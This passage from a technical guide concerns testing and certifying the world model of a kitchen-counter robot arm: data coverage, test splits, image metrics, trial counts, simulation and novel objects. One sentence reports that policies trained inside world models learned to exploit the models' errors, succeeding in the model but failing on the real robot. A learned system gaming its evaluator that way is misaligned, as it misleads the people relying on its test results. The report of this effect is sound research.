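- **Full observation.** The robot observes the whole state, which it cannot do if a mug's weight is invisible.
- **Reach.** The guarantee covers only what a permitted policy can reach within T steps.

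The last assumption matters most near people. If the robot explores an empty room, no movement of its arm can make a person's hand appear, so the guarantee could hold in full for a model with no data on hands. Sukhija and colleagues tested OPAX only in simulation, where it did at least as well as the best alternatives at moving four blocks with a robot arm.

Other theorems add safety guarantees during exploration, with some loss of coverage. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a system can with high probability learn its dynamics to a set tolerance without ever breaking its constraints, by running only policies that remain safe under pessimistic predictions. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, start from a rough linear model and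 enlarge the safe region as uncertainty falls. Many accidents would happen outside the safe region, where a robot that explores this way collects no data.

### Counting examples for the kitchen-counter arm

To find gaps in the exploration, the assessor first lists the positions, contacts, speeds, loads and object properties that the intended use involves. They then divide each into ranges or categories, count the examples of each combination and note the combinations that have none. The arm's logs supply its speeds, and a person or a classifier can label the contacts. Someone also has to weigh the objects, because the images do not show mass.

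Thirty hours of play contain 54,000 back-to-back 2-second windows. Suppose the arm touches nothing in 60% of them. The table divides the other 21,600 by event, load and speed, counting each window once. All the figures are illustrative. Light objects weigh under 300 g, and heavy ones weigh from 300 g to 1 kg. Slow means up to 0.25 m/s, and fast means above 0.25 and up to 0.5 m/s.

| Event | Light, slow | Light, fast | Heavy, slow | Heavy, fast |
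|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, object slides | 9,400 | 2,100 | 1,300 | 40 |
| Carry | 5,200 | 1,150 | 700 | 0 |
| Missed grasp or slip | 900 | 260 | 120 | 6 |
| Collision with another object | 330 | 70 | 18 | 0 |
| Topple | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only 46 windows show a heavy object moving fast, and none of them is a carry, so no data would support a claim that covers fast carries of a full jug. The data include six topples, none of a heavy object.

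Even the large counts can overstate the amount of independent evidence. Suppose the 1,300 slow pushes of heavy objects involve only two pans, with 650 pushes each. If outcomes for the same pan have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard correction divides the count by 1 + 649 × 0.1, or about 66, leaving the equivalent of about 20 independent examples. The assessor should therefore record the number of different objects in each cell as well as the number of windows.

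Five properties with four ranges each make 1,024 combinations, too many for the robot to cover them all. Software testers often cover every pair of values instead, which here means 160 pairs. The assessor could require the same of the robot's exploration, and insist on full combinations only where an error could injure someone.

Some gaps result from sensible precautions. Few developers would leave an arm unattended overnight with open cups of water, and the objects in PlayWorld's three main sets (the bowl, carrot and polar bear, two blocks and a towel) included no liquids. Yet spills are among the main hazards that remain after a protective stop. Unattended play is therefore likely to produce the least data on the objects that make an error dangerous.

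### People are missing from the data

The audit also needs rows for human hands, human bodies and handovers, even though their counts will normally all be zero after unattended play. An assessor who builds the table only from what the robot did will leave those rows out.

A person's hand makes the cup's motion harder to predict because it can hide the cup from the camera, block its path, and move independently of the robot. A handover is especially hard because the cup's motion depends on when the person pulls. The model takes the robot's actions as input but not the person's, so at best it can learn how people usually behave, and it needs examples to do so.

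Pretraining may fill some of these gaps. Yin and colleagues built their world model on a general video generator, whose training videos probably included many hands. Such a model may produce a convincing picture of a hand taking a cup, but that doesn't show it can correctly predict what happens when this arm pushes a cup into someone's fingers. Until other data fill these rows, the model's predictions about people are extrapolation.

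### How exploration biases the sample

How often an event occurs in play data depends on the exploration method, so it is a poor guide to how often the event will occur in use. Collisions make up about 2% of the contact windows in the table, but they could be far more or less common in a working kitchen. With Plan2Explore, the mix of events also changes over time, because disagreement about a situation falls once the robot has practised it.

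A reward for prediction errors can also favour large movements. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, note that large movements change the scene more and so tend to cause larger errors. They corrected for this by rewarding only errors larger than expected for the situation. In simulation, adding the corrected reward to a reward for visual novelty cut image reconstruction error by 14.5%, compared with 6.8% for the uncorrected one. Without such a correction, a kitchen arm might practise wide swings and neglect the careful placements it would make beside a person.

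Disagreement between predictors can also miss errors. Suppose two mugs look identical but one has a heavier base, and the latent state does not record which is which. With enough data, all five predictors will learn to predict the average sliding distance. Their disagreement will then be close to zero, so the robot will explore elsewhere, even though the prediction is wrong for both mugs.

Play data can also be repetitive. Yin and colleagues report that very similar transitions dominate theirs. To compensate, they sorted the data into five groups by how closely the images resembled successful demonstrations. During training, they raised the share drawn from each of the two least similar groups from 5% to 25%. This makes better use of the rare events already in the data but does not add new ones.

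### Why a random split leaks

Repetition also undermines the usual practice of setting aside a random 10% of the data as a test set. Two 20-step windows that start one step apart share 19 steps. If the developer splits overlapping windows at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one of a test window's two immediate neighbours is in the training set. The test then mostly measures how well the model has memorised its training data.

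Training and test windows from the same exploration run still leak information when they do not overlap. Two seconds after a push, the same mug is in almost the same place under the same light, and the resets keep returning objects to the same part of the counter. A low error on such a test is therefore little evidence that the model will predict tomorrow's pushes accurately, and even less that it will do so with another mug.

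The solution is to split the data in larger units. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) shares no trajectories or starting states between training and testing, and reports results separately for objects inside and outside the training data. For the kitchen-counter arm, the developer could hold out whole days of play to test the model on familiar objects, and keep some objects out of play to test it on novel ones. The developer has to do this before training, because deleting a mug from the data afterwards does not undo what the model learned from it.

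### Filling the gaps

The easiest remedy is to make better use of existing recordings. In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a small network to a world model to predict where in each frame the model's errors would be large. They gave more of the training budget to the riskier of 50 simulated tasks, then picked recordings at random within each task. This beat purely random selection on all nine of their measures. However, the network's predictions were rough. The 5% of image patches it rated riskiest overlapped only slightly with the 5% that had the largest errors (0.13, where 1 is a perfect match). The method also chose only from existing recordings, so it could give more weight to the kitchen arm's six topples but could not add new examples.

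New experiments can reveal what earlier exploration missed. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a physics simulator and has an AI coding agent write the missing physics, such as glue that bonds after enough contact. The agent can choose experiments by how much each is expected to reveal about unknown quantities. With a real robot, it learned the force of the wind and the masses of dominoes. Similarly, a kitchen arm could briefly lift each mug to tell the heavy one from the light one that looks the same.

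Simulation can supply failures that would be slow or risky to stage. Zhao and colleagues shifted the position, angle or timing of successful simulated grasps to generate 62,125 trajectories with 96 objects. Such data are needed because existing world models predict object motion poorly. The best of five models had only 10.4% less error than a forecast in which nothing moves, and two had more error than that forecast. Training Cosmos 3 Nano, one of the five, on the simulated data with two extra objectives reduced its error by 28.2% overall and by 35.0% on objects not included in that training.

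These gains are encouraging but uneven. For another model, DreamDojo, object error rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels. Adding data on one kind of contact can also worsen predictions of another. When Zhao and colleagues added failed contacts with a closed gripper to a training set of successful holds, error on such contacts fell by 18.0%, but error on successful holds rose slightly. They measured object motion only in simulation. On real video they measured image quality, which improved but doesn't provide an error in millimetres.

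The world model needs physical data on human hands. An instrumented dummy hand can record the force of a contact that would be unethical to test on a person, provided its stiffness and mass resemble those of a real hand, but it cannot flinch or grab. Recordings of volunteers add real behaviour, at speeds and forces low enough to be safe. These recordings have to show people in the workspace, because data collected by people operating the arm remotely, as in Yin and colleagues' comparison, may contain no more hands than data from unattended play.

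For the kitchen-counter arm, a plan might look like this:

| Gap | Source of new data | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast carries of heavy objects | Targeted sessions with staff present | Objects heavier than those tried |
| Topples and collisions | Simulated failures, then a smaller number of real ones | Effects of friction or contents that the simulator gets wrong |
| Open liquids | Supervised sessions with cold water | Thicker liquids such as soup |
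| A still hand in the object's path | Instrumented dummy hand | Flinching, grabbing and pulling away |
| Handovers | Volunteers, with limited speed and force | Startled, distracted or very young people |

Each new batch needs its own held-out sessions, because examples used for training cannot also be used as test evidence. If gaps remain, the developer should exclude them from the conditions the certificate covers. Where an exclusion depends on people's behaviour, as with a child reaching for the cup, the robot still needs independent protection.

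## Testing predictions on familiar objects

An assessor can compare the model's predictions for familiar objects with what happened on the held-out days of play, which include pushes and carries that the model never saw in training. The test must cover recorded actions and, separately, actions chosen by the planner.

### Replaying recorded actions

For the kitchen-counter arm, each trial of a replay test has four steps:

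1. The assessor picks a random moment in a held-out session and gives the model the observations up to that moment.
2. The model receives the 20 actions that the arm carried out next and predicts all 20 steps, with no further real observations.
3. A tracker locates the object in each predicted frame, and a separate measurement, such as motion capture with markers on the object, gives its true position.
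4. The trial counts as a miss if the prediction is more than 50 mm off at any step.

The model must be tested with the same settings it will have in use. A diffusion model's predictions vary slightly from one run to the next, so if the planner will rely on one prediction per action, the test should score one prediction rather than the best of ten. Shortcuts that save computing time can also affect the results. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies inside several world models, using tasks from the WorldGym benchmark. With only 2 sampling steps per prediction, some models still ranked the policies correctly, but those trained only to reconstruct images did not.

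Yin and colleagues ran a replay test on 533 clips of real manipulation, 436 from robot policies and 97 from people. Annotators sorted the clips into six kinds of interaction. The table shows the average LPIPS for four sets of training data. LPIPS measures how different the predicted images look from the real ones, so lower is better.

| Interaction | Clips | Human demonstrations, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h | Robot play, 30 h, rare events favoured |
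|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98 | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| Missed grasp | 88 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| Slide | 76 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Slip | 89 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Deformation | 90 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Collision | 92 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

With six hours of data each, the model trained on robot play was barely better than the one trained on demonstrations at predicting successes, but clearly better at predicting missed grasps and collisions. Collision predictions got slightly worse with more data, but favouring rare events in training reversed this decline. The test clips are fairly demanding because most come from policies other than the one that collected the play data. But Yin and colleagues deliberately included many failures, so an average over the clips does not estimate how often the model would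 be wrong in ordinary use.

Reporting results separately for successful and failed runs is good practice. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, tested seven models on 100 successful and 100 failed robot runs, and nearly all their scores were worse on the failures. For Cosmos 3, the LPIPS error was 0.142 on successes and 0.213 on failures.

### Why image scores are not enough

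None of these scores measures error in millimetres. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from two images, while SSIM, another common score, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. An image scores well on either if it looks right overall.

A handled object fills only a small part of that picture. PlayWorld's images are 320 by 192 pixels. If an image spans a metre of counter, each pixel covers about 3 mm, and a mug 80 mm wide and 100 mm tall fills 1.3% of the image. Predicting the mug 50 mm too far left changes only 1.7% of the pixels, even though that error equals the arm's whole error allowance. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) reports errors in the moving parts of the image separately, which helps, but those errors are still differences in pixel values.

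Errors in contact timing are also easy to miss. PlayWorld predicts 5 frames per second, so an object moving at 0.5 m/s travels 100 mm between frames. Even at the kitchen arm's 10 steps per second, predicting a contact one step late can put the object 50 mm out of place.

Force is even harder to judge from images. At the hand stiffness given in ISO/TS 15066, a clamped hand reaches the 140 N limit after less than 2 mm of compression, which spans less than one pixel in the image.

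Image scores can even rank models in the wrong order. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured LPIPS on 800 episodes with recorded actions. In a separate test with altered actions, three annotators checked 160 cases for impossible interactions, such as an object rising after the gripper had missed it. An early version of the paper's model had a better LPIPS than GE-Sim 2.0 (0.099 compared with 0.130), but 48% of its videos had interaction defects, compared with 7.5% for GE-Sim 2.0. Further training that rewarded videos with fewer defects cut the model's defect rate to 6%, while its LPIPS barely changed (0.094). The comparison is not exact, because the image scores and defect rates come from different actions, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

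A predicted video can look plausible and still be wrong. When Tu and colleagues trained a model with a reward for physical plausibility alone, it tended to produce nearly motionless scenes, or believable motion that contradicted the robot's actions. The assessor should therefore record physical quantities: the largest position error in each rollout, whether the predicted contact happened, and how early or late it was. To test a claim about force, the assessor needs a force sensor and a model that predicts forces.

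### Letting the planner choose the actions

Replay cannot measure how much the planner magnifies the model's errors by picking the push with the best predicted result. Suppose 1 in 1,000 predictions is badly wrong and the planner compares 100 possible pushes. If the errors are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of those predictions is badly wrong. The planner will choose that push whenever the error makes it look best.

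Yin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained policies inside world models. With prolonged training, a policy could learn to exploit the model's small errors in depth or contact, which raised its success rate in the model but lowered it on the real robot. They suggest stopping training early, based on trials with the real robot.

To measure this effect on the kitchen-counter arm, the assessor lets the planner choose each push, saves the model's prediction before the arm moves, and compares that prediction with the outcome. The certificate should rest mainly on these trials, because its conditions specify the planner. Replay is still useful for finding faults with little effort and for checking events that the planner normally avoids.

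Researchers more often run the whole loop inside the model, as *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes. The policy sees predicted images, chooses actions, and receives the next predicted images. In *SC3-Eval* (2026), the policy proposes 25 actions at a time. The world model uses the first 24 to predict 24 frames for each of three cameras, but keeps only the first 16 frames before the policy chooses again. Many policies also need readings such as joint positions, so *ProWorld* (2026) predicts the robot's state along with the video and feeds both back.

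Once a closed-loop rollout departs from reality, the policy may choose different actions than it would on the real robot. Comparing the rollout with a real run frame by frame then makes little sense, so researchers usually compare success rates. The SC3-Eval system also stops a rollout when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, which happens in about 4.9% of rollouts. This may improve a comparison of policies, but a certification test has to count the stopped rollouts, because they are probably among the hardest and their share is nearly 50 times the kitchen arm's permitted failure rate.

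### Correlation and hallucinated success

The 18 policies in Yin and colleagues' comparison varied widely in skill because their training demonstrations differed in number and quality. That makes the correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates more informative than it would be for 18 similar policies. The correlation is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.95 under a standard approximation. The real success rates are also imprecise, since a policy that succeeds in 10 of its 20 real trials could have a true success rate from 27% to 73%.

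Tu and colleagues report a closer match for their model, HF-WM. They evaluated six policies on the same 90 sessions and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and actual success rates. The predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about two sessions in 90. This is a strong result, but HF-WM replayed each policy's recorded actions, so the policies never had to react to its predicted images. The language model GPT-5 judged whether each predicted video showed a success. With only six policies, the 95% interval for the correlation extends down to about 0.84.

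A high correlation does not rule out a large bias. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and the calculation subtracts each set's own average. Any constant error therefore disappears, as in this invented example:

| Planner | Real success rate | Predicted success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| B | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| C | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
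| D | 80% | 100% | +20 points |

The correlation is exactly 1. Someone choosing the best planner would pick the right one, but would also expect planner D never to fail, although it fails one time in five.

Hallucinated successes produce this kind of optimistic bias. Li and colleagues gave two world models, DreamTrue and the existing Ctrl-World, the recorded actions from 240 episodes in which four policies attempted three two-armed tasks. A physics simulator served as the reference instead of a physical robot. People who did not know which model had made each video judged whether it showed a success. The average error in success rate was 12.9 percentage points for Ctrl-World and 7.1 for DreamTrue. Of the 144 episodes that failed in the simulator, Ctrl-World's videos showed 26 as successes and DreamTrue's showed 12.

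Even DreamTrue's result is far from enough to support a safety claim, since its videos showed 1 in 12 real failures as successes. Its average bias was only +0.4 points because these 12 false successes nearly cancelled out 11 real successes that the videos showed as failures. Counting the two kinds of error separately would reveal both.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

The 3,000 clean trials that the kitchen arm's claim requires follow from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate consistent with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

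p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 92 | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 533 | 0.56% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

The rows for 92 and 533 correspond to PlayWorld's benchmark, which has 533 clips, 92 of which show collisions. If a model met its error limit on all 92 collision clips, that result would support only the claim that its failure rate on collisions is at most 3.2%.

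The assessor must fix the number of trials and the pass mark in advance. A test that allows one miss needs about 4,700 trials to support a failure rate below 0.1%, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. A developer cannot repeat a failed test until the model passes, because a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test on one attempt but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. A good model can also fail by bad luck. Even with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model has a 26% chance of failing the 3,000-trial test.

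Three thousand 2-second rollouts contain 100 minutes of motion. If each trial takes a minute, including the time to reset the objects, the test takes 50 hours, longer than the arm's 30 hours of play.

The total may also obscure a high failure rate on one object. If the certificate lists ten objects and the assessor runs 300 trials on each without a failure, the combined trials support an average failure rate of at most 0.1%, but the trials on any one object support only a limit of 1% for that object. Supporting 0.1% for every object would take 30,000 trials in total.

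Trials within a session share the same lighting and camera alignment, so they are not fully independent. If 3,000 trials come from 30 sessions and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.02, they provide as much information as roughly 1,000 independent trials, enough to support a claimed error rate of about 0.3%.

The measurement can fail as well. If the tracker overlooks half of the real misses, 3,000 trials with no detected misses show only that the true rate is below about 0.2%. Automated video judges need particular care. Li and colleagues trained one to detect interaction defects, and it agreed with human labels on 83% of test videos. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* checked its judge against 48 real episodes with human labels. Even a perfect score on 48 episodes would show only that the judge's error rate is below about 6%.

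### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

The target for a safety function is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. If these failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T ≈ 3/λ. The limit for performance level d is 10⁻⁶ per hour, so T is about 3 million hours, or 342 years on one arm. At 1,800 predictions an hour, the arm would make 5.4 billion predictions in that time.

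Software engineers have long faced this difficulty. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system whose probability of failure over a 10-hour mission could be at most 10⁻⁹. At that limit, the average time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, which means more than a million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

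Level d is much less demanding. A hundred arms running continuously could accumulate 3 million hours in about three and a half years, if they all used the same model in similar conditions. But those hours would come from a fleet already at work, and the developer needs evidence before letting people rely on the model.

Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes feasible when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run through them quickly. Faster computers are of limited help in testing a world model. The model may predict a 2-second push in a fraction of a second, but checking the prediction still requires a real 2-second push.

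Fixing each error as it appears does not solve the problem either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports failure data from a command and control program whose developers removed faults during testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, but the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, leaving rarer ones that take longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in it requires another long run without failures. Retraining a world model has the same risk on a larger scale, because it can change every prediction.

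Littlewood and Strigini also point out that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that reliability in one environment does not predict reliability in another. For the kitchen arm, this means sampling test pushes in the proportions the planner will produce. A test with too many gentle pushes would make the model look better than it is.

In a 2011 follow-up, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so these arguments do not set a fixed numerical ceiling. They noted that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing possible, but that the limiting factor could then become the trustworthiness of the test equipment and of the method for judging results. For a world model, that concern applies directly to the simulator and the object tracker.

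### Combining real and simulated trials

Simulated trials can still reduce the number of real trials needed, if there are enough real ones to correct the simulator's bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SureSim. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many predictions with a few trusted measurements.

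SureSim runs n + N situations in simulation and repeats n of them, chosen at random, on the real robot. If Y is a real result and f the matching simulated one, the estimated real success rate is:

average of f over all n + N situations + average of (Y − f) over the n real ones

Suppose a robot succeeds in 78% of 760 simulated situations. In the 60 of these that it also tried for real, it succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality. The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 68%. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval, which stays valid for small samples.

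The guarantee holds only if the situations are drawn independently from the population of interest, the ones to run for real are chosen at random, and each real trial has a matching simulation. The simulations reduce the number of real trials needed only if the correction Y − f varies less than the real results do.

In tests with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% for one policy and more than 20% for another. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the first policy narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. In a third case, where simulated and real results had almost no correlation, the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed. The extra simulated objects came from a separate digital library and were filtered to resemble the real ones, so they only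 approximately met the requirement that all objects come from one population.

A 25% saving would cut 3,000 real trials to 2,250, but it would not make 3 million hours feasible. Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator to estimate how well policies perform, and left world models to future work. Checking a world model's accuracy requires a separate simulator, because the model's error rate cannot be determined from its predictions alone.

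The condition on the correction is hard to meet when errors are rare. Suppose the world model misses its 50 mm limit in 1 of 1,000 real pushes. The simulator helps only if it predicts misses on nearly the same pushes. If it wrongly predicts misses on another 3 in 1,000, the correction varies more than the real results, and the simulations don't reduce the number of real trials needed. Simulation is probably more useful here for finding situations worth testing in a real trial.

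### What a pass covers

If the kitchen arm completes 3,000 independent planner-chosen trials without a miss, the assessor can support the claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for the listed objects as a group, on that counter, with that planner and model version. The result shows that the model interpolates well, meaning that it predicts new pushes that resemble those in its play data.

There is less evidence near the edges of the explored range. In the arm's play data, fast pushes of heavy objects made up 40 of 21,600 contact windows. If the planner produced these pushes at the same rate, 3,000 trials would include about six, and six trials without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 39%. The assessor can add trials for such cases, or the developer can exclude them from the certificate.

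## Testing predictions on novel objects

The 3,000 clean trials cover only the ten objects on the certificate's list. The result does not apply to a different mug that someone in the household buys later, and few people would want an arm limited to those ten objects. To extend the claim to objects the arm has never handled, the assessor has to define a population of objects, test the arm on a random sample from it, and infer from the sample to the rest.

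### Choosing the objects

An object can be novel without being hard to predict. *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026) tested a robot on new boxes that were slightly larger than its training boxes. The robot separated one box from a cluster in 80% of ten trials, compared with 65% for the familiar boxes. The novel boxes were easier because their extra width left the gripper more room for error. Ten trials are also too few to show a real difference, since the 95% interval for the 80% success rate runs from 44% to 97%. A developer who picks the test objects can unintentionally get a flattering result like this.

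For the kitchen-counter arm, the population might be every rigid item under 1 kg in one shop's kitchen range. The assessor lists the items, selects from the list with a random number generator and buys the items selected. The certificate reports failures per prediction, so a mug that the arm moves twenty times a day should have a better chance of selection than a fish kettle used once a year. With this weighting, the result describes a share of the arm's handling rather than a share of the shop's products.

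The definition should also cover contents. A full jug and an empty one can move differently, so the assessor should randomly select a fill level along with each jug, with probabilities based on how people use jugs.

The sampled objects must stay out of all training. The simplest way to ensure this is to buy them after the developer has frozen the model. It is harder to keep similar objects out of pretraining. Yin and colleagues started from a general video generator and trained it on DROID, a large set of robot recordings, before adding any play data. Something very like the sampled mug probably appears in that data, and nobody can check every frame. The assessor can at least search the robot recordings, which pair actions with outcomes, and avoid standard sets such as the YCB objects, which many robotics laboratories share. The assessor can also alter the objects, for example by gluing a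 steel disc inside the base of a common mug, so that no earlier video of that mug shows how it now moves.

Each object can serve as a novel object only once. If the model fails on a jug and the developer retrains it with that jug, the jug is no longer novel and the next test needs a fresh draw of objects. The same applies if the model keeps learning during the test.

### Recording physical properties

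Video often doesn't reveal why a prediction failed, so the assessor should measure each object before the test.

| Property | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and balance point | Scales; balancing the object on an edge | An off-centre weight makes a pushed object turn |
| Friction | Tilt a piece of the counter until the object slides; the coefficient is the tangent of the angle | At 0.5 m/s, an object slides 42 mm at a coefficient of 0.3 and 85 mm at 0.15 |
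| Shape | 3D scan, including the base | Determines where contact occurs and how easily the object topples |
| Stiffness | Force needed to squeeze it by 1 mm | A soft object deforms in the gripper and may slip |
| Contents | Type, fill level and whether a lid is closed | Liquid sloshes, and loose contents shift the balance point |

A hidden property such as friction can cause a large error. If the model assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3 and the true value is 0.15, the prediction is off by about 42 mm, most of the 50 mm limit, even if every other part of it is right.

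Sometimes the object's recent history also matters. Liang and colleagues give the example of two glued blocks that look the same in two lifts but come apart in one and hold together in the other, depending on how long the glue has cured. A pan of sauce that has set overnight is a similar case in a kitchen.

These records also show which parts of the population the sample barely covers. If the heaviest object drawn weighs 600 g, the sample provides little evidence about 900 g objects, even though the population includes them.

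### New appearance and new physics

An object can be new in how it looks or in how it moves, and a test should separate the two, for example by using matched pairs. A recoloured can moves exactly like the original, so any extra error comes from its appearance. A 330 ml aluminium can half full of water looks the same from the side as an empty one but weighs about 14 times as much. A model may predict the motion of the recoloured can perfectly and that of the half-full can badly, and an average over both would hide this difference.

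*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) tested something close to the recoloured can. Its system uses a world model to predict the result of a proposed movement, and a vision-language model corrects the movement if the prediction shows a problem. The researchers first trained the world model on ten failed attempts to put a green can in a basket. The planner then succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the green can and 12 of 20 with a purple can it had never seen. Without the world model, the success rate was 10% for both.

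The world model clearly helped, and it predicted the purple can's collision with the basket rim without any data on that can. But the comparison between colours is weak. With 20 trials each, the 10-point gap has a 95% interval from roughly −19 to +39 points, so the new colour might have made no difference or a large one. Success also depends on more than prediction. In six of the 14 failures the can had too little clearance over the rim, in four the robot released it slightly outside the basket, and in four it slipped from the gripper.

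Hidden physical differences also caused failures in early work. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) had a robot use a learned video model to push objects it had not encountered in training. In one failure, the model misjudged the mass of an empty bottle. The robot touched the bottle in a reasonable place to turn it, but the bottle slid along with the arm instead of rotating.

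In *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration*, Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026) tested a simulated robot on objects that look identical but have their weight in different places. The robot had to lift a bar and hold it level. The demonstrations covered three weight positions, and the test added four new ones. The method learns a model of how the bar responds, with a single number representing the weight's position. During the lift, it adjusts that number to reduce the gap between predicted and actual observations.

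| Method | Success, familiar weight positions | Success, new weight positions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard policy | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| Standard policy with a longer history | 85.6% | 6.7% |
| Proposed method, using exact object positions | 96.7% | 30.0% |
| Proposed method, using images | 92.2% | 32.5% |

All four methods did far worse on the new positions, although the bar looked the same. A test that varied only colour and shape would not have revealed this drop.

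The gap was small in another experiment, in which a real robot pushed a box with a sliding weight inside. After extra training, the robot's success rate was 66.7% with the weight in five familiar positions and 63.9% with it in six new ones. Both groups lay along the same slider, which may explain why the rates were so close. Both experiments measured whether the robot completed the task, so they give only indirect evidence about prediction error.

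No model can reliably predict the first push on a new object if what makes the object different is invisible. *MetaPusher* (Lee, Golestaneh and colleagues, 2026) notes that perception alone cannot reveal an object's friction or mass distribution. Contact can, but the robot may act before its estimate is updated. In another of Kajitsuka and colleagues' tasks, the estimate sometimes stayed near its starting value after a pouch had tilted in the gripper, and the robot tried to insert the pouch anyway. The assessor should therefore report errors on first contact separately from errors on later pushes. If the first-contact errors are much larger, the developer could have the arm give each new object a slow first push, away from people.

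### What counts as a pass

A statement such as "95% of objects would pass" is meaningful only if the assessor has defined what it means for one object to pass. For the kitchen-counter arm, the assessor might have the planner choose 50 pushes and carries with the object, starting with no data on it. The object would pass if no point on it were ever more than 50 mm from its predicted position during any of the 2-second rollouts.

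Motion-capture markers are practical for ten familiar objects, but attaching them to dozens of new ones takes time and changes how the objects look. *DepthWorld* (2026) uses a method without markers. It tracks points through the real video, then uses depth measurements and the camera's known position to convert each point to a 3D position. It excludes points on the robot, so that predicting the arm's motion doesn't improve a model's score, and points outside the workspace, because the floor and walls would otherwise dominate the error. On a kitchen counter, the assessor should keep only points on the handled object, since the counter doesn't move and would dilute the average.

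The score should also keep position and rotation separate. Lee and colleagues measured error as the squared position error plus 0.2 times the squared rotation error. If positions are in metres and angles in radians, a rotation error of 6 degrees adds about as much to that score as a position error of 47 mm. A combined score works well for training and comparing methods, but an assessor could not tell from it whether a pan's handle had stayed within its limit.

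Passing is weaker evidence about an individual object than it may appear. Fifty trials without a miss show only, with 95% confidence, that the model's miss rate on that object is at most 5.8%. An object with a true miss rate of 2% would still pass 36% of the time.

### Why the object is the unit of evidence

Suppose the assessor tests 20 objects with 50 pushes each. These 1,000 trials are not independent, just as the repeated pushes of two pans in the arm's play data were not. The within-object correlation measures how similar the results for one object are. If it is 0, every push is independent evidence, and if it is 1, the other 49 pushes of an object always give the same result as the first.

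The correction used for the pans divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per object and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same object. With 50 trials per object and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 64 independent ones.

| Objects | Trials per object | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials |
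|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Running ten times as many trials with the same 20 objects adds almost no information, while spreading the original 1,000 trials over 200 objects multiplies the information by seven. At a correlation of 0.3, repeated trials with one object can never provide more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent trials. Supporting the arm's claimed rate of 1 miss in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials, so the assessor would need at least 900 different objects to support that rate for novel objects. The correlation of 0.3 is illustrative. A real assessor would have to estimate it from a pilot test, and an estimate from 20 objects would be rough.

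A simpler approach avoids the correlation by giving each object a single result, pass or fail. The zero-failure calculation from the test on familiar objects then applies to objects instead of trials. If only 95% of the population would pass, the chance that n randomly drawn objects all pass is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59.

| Objects drawn, all passing | Share of the population that would pass, at 95% confidence |
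|---|---|
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

These numbers assume a large population. If the shop's range contains only 200 items, 47 passing objects are enough for the 95% claim.

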